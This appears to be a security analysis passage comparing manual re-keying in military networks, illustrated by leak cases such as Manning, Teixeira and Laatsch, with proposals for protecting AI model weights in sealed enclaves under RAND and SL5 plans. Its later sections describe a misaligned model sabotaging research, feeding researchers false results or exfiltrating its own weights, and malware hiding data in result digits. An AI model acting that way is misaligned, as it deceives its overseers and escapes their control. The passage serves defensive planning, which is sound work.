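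Nobody seems to know how often clerks make these mistakes, partly because a mistake is noticed only if someone who knows the secret reads the unclassified copy. One mistake probably does limited damage, since a clerk types only a sentence or two at a time, whereas a wrong disc or a bad guard rule can release far more. For formatted data, a well-tested guard should still cause fewer accidental releases than a clerk. The advantage is much smaller for free text, where a human reviewer can make the same misjudgements as a clerk.

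### Three deliberate leaks

Chelsea Manning, Jack Teixeira and Nathan Laatsch all had authorised access to classified systems, but they copied the material in different ways.

| | Method | Amount | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manning, 2009–2010 | Downloaded files and copied them to disc | Hundreds of thousands of documents | Someone she had confided in told the FBI |
| Teixeira, 2022–2023 | Typed out text, then photographed documents | Posts over about a year | The FBI arrested him after he had posted documents online; colleagues had seen warning signs months earlier |
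| Laatsch, 2025 | Copied reports onto notepaper and typed them up | Nine documents, then more than 20 | A tip from outside his agency |

The U.S. Army (2011) charged Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, over conduct between November 2009 and May 2010. The material she took included battlefield reports, diplomatic cables and video clips, according to The Washington Times (2013). eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach* describes testimony that she had written a script to download files automatically, using a program that was not standard on military computers. Because software did most of the copying, she could take far more than she could have read.

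Manning then told a hacker, Adrian Lamo, about the leak in an online chat in May 2010. The New American reports that Lamo told the FBI, and that this led to her arrest. She was therefore caught because of what she told an outsider, even though she had copied a huge number of files from a military network.

Teixeira maintained computers at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, which gave him access to JWICS, the top secret network. The FBI believed that he began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. At first he posted paragraphs he had rewritten. Around January 2023 he started posting photographs of documents instead. He took the documents home, reportedly because he worried that someone would catch him transcribing at work. The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691) Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security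 Information* (2023) is the main public account of how his unit handled him.

People in his unit had already seen him reading intelligence reports in the summer of 2022 and again in September, when he was also writing on a sticky note. Someone confronted him about the note and told him to shred it, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he destroyed it. His supervisor recorded the incident in a memo, and the unit ordered him to stop taking notes on classified information. In October, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and seemed to use classified information to answer other questions. In January 2023, a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

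By then, senior members of the squadron knew about three of the four incidents. They gave security officials a much milder account of them and none of the memos, and no inquiry followed. The Inspector General concluded that three people understood their duty to report what they knew and intentionally failed to do so. The report attributes this to fear that security officials might "overreact". If any of the three had come forward, the leak might have ended several months earlier. The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, about 14 months after the first suspected posts, and he pleaded guilty the following year. The report leaves the criminal investigation to the FBI and doesn't explain how agents traced him.

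Laatsch was a computer specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where he monitored the agency's systems for leaks. In early 2025 he e-mailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information. That government contacted the United States, according to ClearanceJobs, a trade publication for people with clearances. The FBI identified Laatsch from pictures of identity cards he had attached as proof, and an agent began writing to him, pretending to represent the foreign government.

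The Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* dates the tip to March 2025, before any of the copying described in the court record. That order matters for judging how well the DIA's own security worked. Over three days at the end of April, Laatsch wrote out reports at his desk and carried the pages out of the building. On 1 May he left a thumb drive in a park, containing nine typed documents with markings as high as top secret. He copied more reports between 15 and 27 May, and the FBI arrested him on 29 May after he had handed over more than 20 further documents.

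Cameras inside the DIA recorded Laatsch taking the notes and hiding them in his clothing, according to ALXnow's local news report *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. Investigators already suspected him, and ClearanceJobs says it isn't clear whether the cameras were already there or the agency installed them to watch him. The case therefore shows that video can confirm hand-copying, but not that it would have identified Laatsch without the tip.

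Laatsch pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him in January 2027. *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) reported that no foreign government received the documents, because the FBI controlled both handovers. The FBI decided when he could deliver documents and when to stop him, so the number of documents is a poor guide to how much a leaker would take if nobody were watching.

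In a note on the thumb drive, which ClearanceJobs quotes, Laatsch wrote that many of the reports had taken 40 to 60 minutes each to copy and often filled two notebook pages. At that speed, nine reports would take six to nine hours. He had avoided reports that were much longer than usual. He couldn't promise that every word was right, but he thought any mistakes were too minor to change the meaning. He had kept the classification markings where he could, which clerks who re-key data often can't do.

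### What hand-copying leaves behind

Security software can record when someone opens, copies, prints or e-mails a file, or connects a drive. If a person reads a report on screen and copies it onto paper by hand, the software records only that the file was opened. Tools that detect unusual transfers don't help, because no file is transferred. Security staff have to rely on the access log, people who sit nearby, and physical checks such as cameras and bag searches.

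An access log is most useful for catching people who read material their job doesn't require. Teixeira needed JWICS to do maintenance, but he didn't need to read the intelligence on it. If a person or program had compared a log of the reports he opened with his duties, they could have questioned his reading before any colleague noticed the sticky note. An intelligence analyst who leaked reports on their own subject would be much harder to spot this way.

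Logs can also help after a leak. The Justice Department's *Former DIA Employee Pleads Guilty to Leaking Classified Information to Journalists* reports that Frese, a DIA employee, searched classified systems on at least 30 occasions in 2018 for information on topics he had discussed with two journalists. Investigators can look for searches that match the leaked information even if the leaker never copied a file. But they first have to know what leaked, and by then it is usually too late to prevent the damage.

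A more recent case lets us compare printing and note-taking by the same person. *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (Johnson, 2026), an FBI agent's statement to a court, describes the evidence against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor who administered classified systems. Johnson says that Perez-Lugones pasted screenshots of a secret report into an unmarked document and printed it in October 2025. One of the report's four closing points was illegible because of how he had cropped the screenshot. Three days later, the *Washington Post* published an article that quoted only the other three, which links the article to that copy.

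Copying by hand leaves no record of the copying on the computer, so Johnson's account of the notes depends on what people saw. On 7 January 2026, observers watched Perez-Lugones look back and forth between the classified screen and a yellow notepad while he wrote, then leave with a page. Access records also showed that he had viewed a report on 5 January, and an article the next day included specific numbers from it.

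Another ClearanceJobs article says Perez-Lugones's employer detected the activity, which brought in the FBI. This is more encouraging than the Laatsch case because the first warning came from inside. But he had allegedly been printing documents for months, so the case doesn't clearly show whether an employer can detect hand-copying. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted for Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense* announced his indictment by a grand jury, but an indictment does not establish guilt.

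Colleagues have the best view of someone writing at a desk, but they have to recognise that something is wrong and report it to the right person. In Teixeira's unit, many people thought that anyone with a clearance and an account could read anything on JWICS. The unit had also encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The Air Force Inspector General called this improper, partly because it made it less clear what a technician was allowed to know. On some night shifts, only a three-person crew was in the building, and its members could be alone for hours.

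More supervision would help only up to a point. Captain Casey Fulton, Manning's supervising officer, told the hearing that "we can't supervise everyone every second of the day", Silicon UK reported. Cameras have a similar limit, because someone has to watch the footage, and copying a secret report looks much like ordinary work.

All of these people were caught, so their cases can't show how much hand-copying goes unnoticed. They suggest that monitoring files and networks is a weak defence against hand-copying, and Teixeira apparently worried less about such monitoring than about being seen at his desk.

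### Would they have leaked anyway?

Supporters of manual transfer can reply that these cases are not an argument against re-keying. Laatsch and Teixeira weren't transfer clerks, and neither used an approved procedure for moving data between networks. A guard between the networks would not have stopped them, because they copied from screens they were allowed to use. Even if the military automated every transfer, thousands of its employees would still read secrets on screens and could copy them by hand.

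This is mostly right about whether someone leaks, but the available ways of copying greatly affect how much they can take. At 40 minutes a document, one person would need more than thirty years of full-time work to copy 100,000 documents by hand. Many of Manning's documents were probably shorter than Laatsch's reports, but even at ten times his speed the job would take over three years. Blocking discs, as the military did by default on SIPRNet in late 2010, can therefore make a leak much smaller without preventing it.

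Even where discs are blocked, leakers may not have to copy by hand. Teixeira photographed documents in 2023, and the Inspector General found that nobody monitored print jobs in his building. Perez-Lugones also allegedly used a printer. A site that locks its disc drives but lets anyone print without a record still leaves a quick way to take out a lot of material.

A small leak can also do serious harm. Someone who copies by hand has to be selective, and will probably take whatever seems most valuable. Laatsch chose his reports partly by guessing what the foreign government would want. One sentence can identify an informant, and the documents Teixeira photographed included troop locations in a current war. Bulk leaks carry a different danger, because recipients can search the files for things the leaker never noticed. Hand-copying therefore limits how many secrets get out, but the number of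 documents doesn't show how much damage that prevents.

The effort of copying by hand might also deter some people. Someone can copy a folder to a disc on impulse in a few minutes, but filling a notebook takes hours, during which they could change their mind or a colleague could walk past. There is no good evidence on how many potential leakers this deters. It didn't deter Laatsch, who had expected the copying to be slow and resumed it two weeks after his first delivery.

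### When everyone takes notes

Re-keying could still help a leaker indirectly, by making note-taking normal. Teixeira's sticky note attracted attention because a computer technician had no reason to write down intelligence. In an office where clerks copy from classified screens all day, the same note might have gone unnoticed. If ten clerks each write 15 notes during a shift and someone adds two for another purpose, those two are among 152. The access log also becomes less useful, because the clerks have to open the records to do their work.

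Manning's unit had a similar problem with discs. Analysts there routinely loaded music, films and games onto SIPRNet computers, according to eWeek, and earlier reports claimed that Manning copied data onto CDs that appeared to contain Lady Gaga's music. If so, discs that should have been suspicious looked like everyone else's. A strict supervisor could have ended the analysts' habit because it broke the rules, but a re-keying clerk takes notes as part of the job.

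John Bolton's case shows how little attention notes attract when someone is expected to take them. Michigan Public (2026) reported that prosecutors told the court Bolton regularly made handwritten notes that included national defence information while he was President Trump's national security adviser, from April 2018 to September 2019. He allegedly used his computer to rewrite notes from the White House and other secure places. According to KEYT, the indictment said he had shared more than a thousand pages of diary-like entries. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. National Security Advisor John R. Bolton, II Pleads Guilty* says the recipients were two family members who had no authority to see classified information.

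The criminal investigation began only in 2022, KEYT says, after hackers linked to Iran had broken into Bolton's e-mail. He pleaded guilty to one count of retaining national defence information, and on 4 December 2026 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison. His lawyer said Bolton had believed he was allowed to write diaries, according to Newsday's *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). The case is only loosely comparable to a clerk's, because a national security adviser has far more freedom. But it shows that notes can leave secure rooms for well over a year without prompting an investigation, even when they eventually fill a thousand pages.

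The simplest remedy is to do without paper. A clerk with the two screens side by side can usually type straight from one to the other, so handwritten notes become unusual again. Strub's experiment suggested that this should also reduce copying errors. Where clerks do need notes, a site could issue numbered pages and collect them at the end of each watch. Somebody would have to count the pages and make sure they were destroyed. Nobody did this for the one note that Teixeira's colleagues knew about.

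## Copying research results by hand out of an enclave that holds model weights

AI companies have begun to plan networks like the military's to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief with the weights can run it for very little. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also remove the safeguards and spread an unrestricted version.

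A weight enclave is a sealed computing environment that holds a model's weights and tightly limits what may leave. Researchers studying the model need results from inside the enclave, such as test scores or measurements of how the model processes a sentence. If no automatic path connects the enclave to their ordinary computers, someone could re-key the results outside, as a military clerk re-keys a delivery time.

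### Plans for sealing the weights

RAND, an American policy research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 most professional hackers who aren't making a special effort. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and a company's own disgruntled employees. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hacking groups. Level 5 should plausibly stop most of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states.

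The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top one. Some thought the level 3 measures would keep anyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

In 2025, AI companies were still far from having such an enclave. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published that year by the research organisation FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from the same month as the talk, describes an early step toward an enclave. The company had set preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the environments that hold its weights, and its systems could block suspicious traffic.

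The most detailed plan for level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). A non-profit task force that includes engineers from the leading AI companies published the first draft in March. It describes an air-gapped network where researchers develop and test models, with one or more weight enclaves inside it. Work that needs the weights directly takes place in an enclave. This includes training, running the model, and mechanistic interpretability, which is the study of the computations inside a model.

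A result must cross two boundaries to get out. It goes from the enclave to the surrounding network through an automatic channel with a hardware speed limit. The surrounding network has no outside connections, so a result can go further only if somebody carries it. A researcher who works entirely within the surrounding network wouldn't need to re-key anything. Hand-copying would come up when someone wants, for example, to publish a number in a paper or send it to an outside evaluator.

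RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a building for the narrower job of running a finished model. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, connects them with one-way data diodes, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND says organisations could build these centres today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but says their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

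Those limits would be especially awkward for research, because an interpretability researcher may write new code every day, whereas an emergency service can keep sending the same kinds of queries to a fixed program. A diode that lets research results out would also let secrets out.

### What the plans require of results

RAND's level 3 offers three ways for staff to work with weights without being able to copy them. In the first, researchers use only functions that the security team has approved, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer. The team has to choose these functions carefully, because even one that reads out a single weight could let a thief copy the whole model by running it once for each weight.

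The second approach lets researchers run any code they like but limits how much data comes out. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour. (It describes this as about 100 bits per second, but the rate is nearly 900, so it probably meant bytes.) Over a year, the server could send out about 3.5 gigabytes, or 0.35% of a one-terabyte model. RAND also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Fifty full quotas would total 600 gigabytes a year, far above RAND's own example of a yearly limit, which is 1% of the weights.

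The third arrangement is a sealed room, which comes closest to the military practice. Engineers can do anything with the weights, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in electronic devices. RAND considers this promising for work that needs great flexibility, though expensive and hard to scale. It relies on the assumption that "people's memory, paper, etc." can carry very little data.

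At level 5, the restrictions also cover paper. RAND says that material should rarely leave the isolated network, and that several people must review and approve anything that does, including physical documents. A researcher with a handwritten page of results would need the same approvals as one with a disc. No more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month by all methods combined. For a one-terabyte model, that is 5% of the weights every month, so most of the protection has to come from the approvals.

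Thiergart and colleagues rely more on the speed limit between the enclave and the outer network, but have not yet decided what it should be. They suggest saving capacity by processing results inside the enclave, where software could average many measurements or send only a model's answer without the reasoning text that preceded it. Transfers too large for the channel have to go on encrypted physical media.

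These plans limit what leaves an enclave, but the argument for copying results by hand has to be inferred from RAND's assumption about paper and from the military's experience.

### Slow for weights, quick for secrets

At 200 characters a minute, a person can type 96,000 characters in an eight-hour day. If each character carried one byte, copying a one-terabyte model (a trillion bytes) would take about 10 million working days, or more than 40,000 years at 250 days a year. It would actually take longer, because an ordinary keyboard has too few characters to represent every byte with one keystroke.

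A thief wouldn't need to copy all of the weights. RAND advises companies to assume that a copy with only four bits per weight would still work well, and that even a quarter of some models might be dangerous. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, these two shortcuts together reduce a terabyte to about 62 gigabytes. One person typing that with a set of 64 characters, at six bits each, would need about 3,500 years. Fifty people, the most that RAND would allow to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, would need nearly 70 years.

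Copying results by hand protects the weights extremely well, as long as nobody smuggles in a camera or a drive, because a typist moves only about 20 bits per second and can't type around the clock. RAND's example server moves nearly 900 bits per second.

Requiring researchers to copy results by hand offers almost no protection for anything short. A table of 500 six-digit numbers (3,000 digits) takes 15 minutes to type, as does a one-page description of a new training method. A 256-bit encryption key, written as 64 characters, takes about 20 seconds. This is one reason researchers should never see the keys that protect the weights.

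The training method may be very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examined how companies could protect the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a single idea that halved the cost of training would be worth about eight months of progress.

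Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such ideas are often compact and easy to pass on. They can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see, and a researcher who understands one can carry it out in memory. Many people also need to know parts of them to do their jobs. The experts consulted for the study rated recruiting or deceiving employees as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

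Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. Hand-copying can work against this, because whoever copies a results table also reads it. If a company assigns the copying to a pool of clerks, each clerk will gradually see results from many projects. It would be safer for each team to copy its own results.

### Mistakes in a results table

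If a researcher copies the 500 numbers with an error rate of 0.3%, about what careful people achieve with a well-designed form, the table will contain 1.5 errors on average. If errors are independent, there is a 78% chance of at least one. At an error rate of 1%, the average rises to five. Double entry at the pooled clinical rate of 0.14% would still leave about an even chance of at least one error.

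The harm from a typing error depends on which digits it changes. Suppose one version of a model scores 71.4% on a test and another scores 71.9%. If someone types 17.4 for the first, the error will be obvious to anyone who plots the results. But 72.4 will look plausible and put the first version ahead, so a researcher may spend a week on the wrong version.

Researchers can do more about typing errors than military clerks can, because they often write both the program that displays the table and the program that receives it. For a row of ten numbers, the first program could multiply the first number by 1, the second by 2, and so on up to 10, add the results, divide by 97, and show the remainder as a two-digit check at the end of the row. The second program would recalculate it. Because 97 is prime, the check catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two different neighbouring digits. It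 also catches nearly all swaps of two entire numbers. For 50 rows, the checks add 100 digits, which take 30 seconds to type.

Each table should also include the name and time of the experiment that produced it. Otherwise a researcher could copy yesterday's results accurately and believe they came from today's run.

Six digits are usually more than a researcher needs, and the extra ones create a security risk. Malicious software in the enclave could replace the last three digits of every number with data of its own, and a careful typist would copy those digits exactly. Across 500 numbers, this would hide about 620 bytes, enough for 19 encryption keys. Rounding to three digits would remove most of the room for hidden data and halve the typing time.

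For sealed networks, the level 5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least two authorised people to be present in any area with access to protected information. This would help with accuracy, because the second person could read the numbers back or type them separately for comparison. But 15 minutes of copying would then take half an hour of staff time. If 30 researchers each copied four such tables a day, copying would take up 60 hours of skilled work daily.

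### What is too big to copy

Much of what researchers need is in forms other than tables, such as graphs. A simple line graph with 50 points is manageable, since someone can copy its 100 numbers and redraw it outside. A scatter plot of 20,000 points has 40,000 numbers, which would take two and a half working days to type at six digits each. A rough sketch would show the general shape but lose the unusual points, which are often the reason for making the plot.

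Activations are far harder to copy by hand. These are the numbers a model computes as it processes each piece of text, and interpretability researchers study them to work out how it reached an answer. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 activations per word, would produce a million numbers for every word. At four characters per number, copying the activations for a single word would take about 42 working days.

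Typing out a training log of 100,000 lines, each 100 characters long, would take 104 working days. People would therefore copy only the lines that looked important. When a run fails for an unknown reason, they may leave out the line that explains the failure.

Researchers who copy results out by hand would end up asking questions with short answers. For instance, they might record that a model refused 83 of 100 dangerous requests, but not copy its answers to the other 17. That would be enough to track progress, but to understand the failures, someone would have to read those 17 answers inside the enclave.

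### Data centres for statistics and rooms for source code

In economics and health research, governments already let outsiders analyse confidential records, such as individual tax returns or hospital stays, without taking them away. The researchers work on systems in secure research centres and can't export files themselves. Staff check each table before release to make sure nobody could use it to identify a person or company. If a table shows the combined sales of only two firms, for example, either firm could subtract its own sales to find the other's.

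These checks typically take days, and a large or unusual request can take longer. Centres generally apply the same rules to handwritten notes, so a number copied from the screen onto a notepad can't leave until someone has checked it.

When one software company accuses another of copying its technology, the court may order the accused company to show its source code to the other side's experts. The experts usually read it on a computer with no network connection, in a room where they can't use phones or drives, and they can request printouts of limited sections. The rules vary by case, but they commonly allow handwritten notes as long as the expert doesn't copy out the code itself.

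The code room is the better model for protecting weights, because it lets experts leave with their conclusions but makes it impractical to take the whole program. It does not suit algorithmic insights, since a page of conclusions may be exactly what a competitor wants. A company worried about those insights would also have to check the notes, as the statistical centres do.

The statistical centres can also decide more easily what to release, because they can write fairly precise rules, such as requiring every figure to be based on a minimum number of people. An AI company would struggle to write a similar rule for research results, because whether a reader can infer a method from a number depends on what the reader already knows.

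### Comparing the ways out

A company has four main options for getting results to its researchers. The table compares them for the 500-number table and for the ten-megabyte log, assuming a channel with RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour.

| Option | 500-number table | Ten-megabyte log | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by hand | 15 minutes, plus checking | 104 working days | Copying errors, and no automatic record of what left |
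| Reviewed export on a disc | The wait for a reviewer, plus a few minutes | About 110 hours to read in full | A reviewer can miss something or refuse too much |
| Rate-limited automatic channel | 27 seconds | 25 hours | A short secret can pass without anyone reading it |
| Analysis inside the enclave | No transfer | No transfer | Researchers have to work under the enclave's restrictions |

Reviewing files before they leave the enclave suits results that will go outside the company. It is awkward for everyday research because the reviewer must know the field well enough to recognise a valuable idea. A security officer could check that a file contains no weights but might not see that a graph reveals how the company trains its models. A fellow researcher would notice, but the review would then add to the number of people who know the secret.

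The automatic channel is better than hand-copying for most routine results. It copies exactly, records every byte, and can still be kept far too slow to carry out the weights. The channel's speed limit holds even if an attacker controls every computer in the enclave, as long as hardware enforces it. But hand-copying needs no connection that an attacker could exploit, which would matter most at the outer boundary of a level 5 network, where the plan allows no connections.

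Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought limits on output would be extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the first group some support. Ordinary text compresses very well but weights generally don't, so a company that compresses text before it leaves the enclave can set a much lower limit without reducing what its researchers receive.

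Activations and long logs can realistically be analyzed only inside the enclave, but the level 5 draft would make that slow. Thiergart and colleagues want to ban interactive coding in weight enclaves and require every program to be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. A researcher who wanted to change an experiment slightly after seeing a result would have to submit new code and wait. If each approval took a day, a chain of 20 small experiments that now takes an afternoon would take four working weeks.

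The company could reduce these delays by approving a flexible set of tools in advance. For example, researchers could choose which layer to examine and which text to use without changing the program. The security team would need to test the tools thoroughly, since a sufficiently flexible one could be used to read out the weights. RAND noted in 2024 that many popular tools for debugging and interpretability gave full access to the weights and so met none of its level 3 conditions.

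Dedicated hardware could eventually let researchers outside the enclave use a model without anyone having access to its weights. *AI Security Priorities* describes devices built only to hold and run a model, which would be simpler than a general-purpose AI chip and therefore easier to prove secure. Researchers would still need some way to study the activations, and each function added to the device would give attackers another possible way in.

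It would be sensible for most companies to analyse large datasets inside the enclave, send small summaries through the limited channel, and have people review anything that leaves the company. Hand-copying would be a poor basis for a research programme, but it makes sense as a temporary measure while engineers build the channel, or for an occasional number that has to cross the outer boundary.

### When AI agents produce the results

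Thiergart and colleagues designed their plan mainly for a company close to automating its AI research. In the plan, the most capable models run inside the enclaves, but the experiments those models design run in confined environments on the outer network, so the models' ideas and instructions have to leave the enclaves throughout the day.

If 1,000 AI agents each wrote a 500-word report every hour, they would produce half a million words an hour, which is too much for people to copy by hand. Copying it all would take more than 200 typists working at 40 words a minute, and just reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 33 people. The company would have to let software transfer most of the reports out of the enclave, or accept that most of them would stay inside.

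The organisation running the enclave could ask another AI model to choose the important reports. This would cut the volume, but people would then depend on that model's judgement about what they need to know. They could check its choices by reading a random sample of the reports it left out, though they would still have to recognise a problem when they read about it. If 1% of those reports contained a serious problem, a sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance.

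Removing the text that models write while working would also save capacity, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. But safety researchers may want that text most of all, because it can show that a model reached a good answer by cheating. It should at least be stored in the enclave, where a person or another program can examine it.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a much tighter arrangement, in which the most capable model would send out only very short answers and a less capable model outside would ask the questions and write the full text. If each answer were a yes or a no, ten answers would contain only ten bits. A person could copy those in a few seconds, which would make hand-copying practical again. But researchers would learn only what the outside model asked about, so a surprising discovery could stay in the enclave.

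### Where the military comparison breaks down

A military clerk who copies from a secret report usually has markings to follow, and an official guide explains what makes a fact secret. New research results have no markings, and the person who produced them may not yet know whether they are important. A company could create its own categories, such as ordinary test scores, results that reveal a training method, and anything derived directly from the weights, but someone would still have to assign each new result to one, often before anyone understood it.

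The data also differs from that in most of the military examples, which concern short, urgent facts that soon go out of date. Research results are usually much larger, but they stay true. A researcher can often wait a day for a reviewer, or repeat an experiment if a number looks wrong. One slow transfer therefore probably does less harm than the military evidence on delay suggests, although the delays add up when each experiment depends on the last.

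The strongest military argument for re-keying, that it keeps malicious files out of the secret system, is also much weaker for an enclave that holds model weights. The enclave needs a constant supply of programs and training data, which nobody could type in, so they have to enter as files even if results are copied out by hand. Thiergart and colleagues deal with this by screening incoming data in a separate area and requiring signed code, though they admit that nobody can yet reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model.

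AI companies face some of the same spies as the military but have fewer ways to guard against them. They can't give their staff government security clearances, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks would be good enough. Researchers also move between competing companies and take what they have learned with them. An engineer who has worked on a training method for a year can remember it without copying anything, whereas Nathan Laatsch needed up to an hour to copy a typical intelligence report.

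Companies also have to consider that the model itself may be working against them. The level 5 draft treats a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but the draft does not yet include measures specifically for this. Slow copying would make it very hard for such a model to send out its own weights, but wouldn't stop it from giving researchers false results. The researchers would have to choose some of the tests themselves and repeat important ones with a different model.
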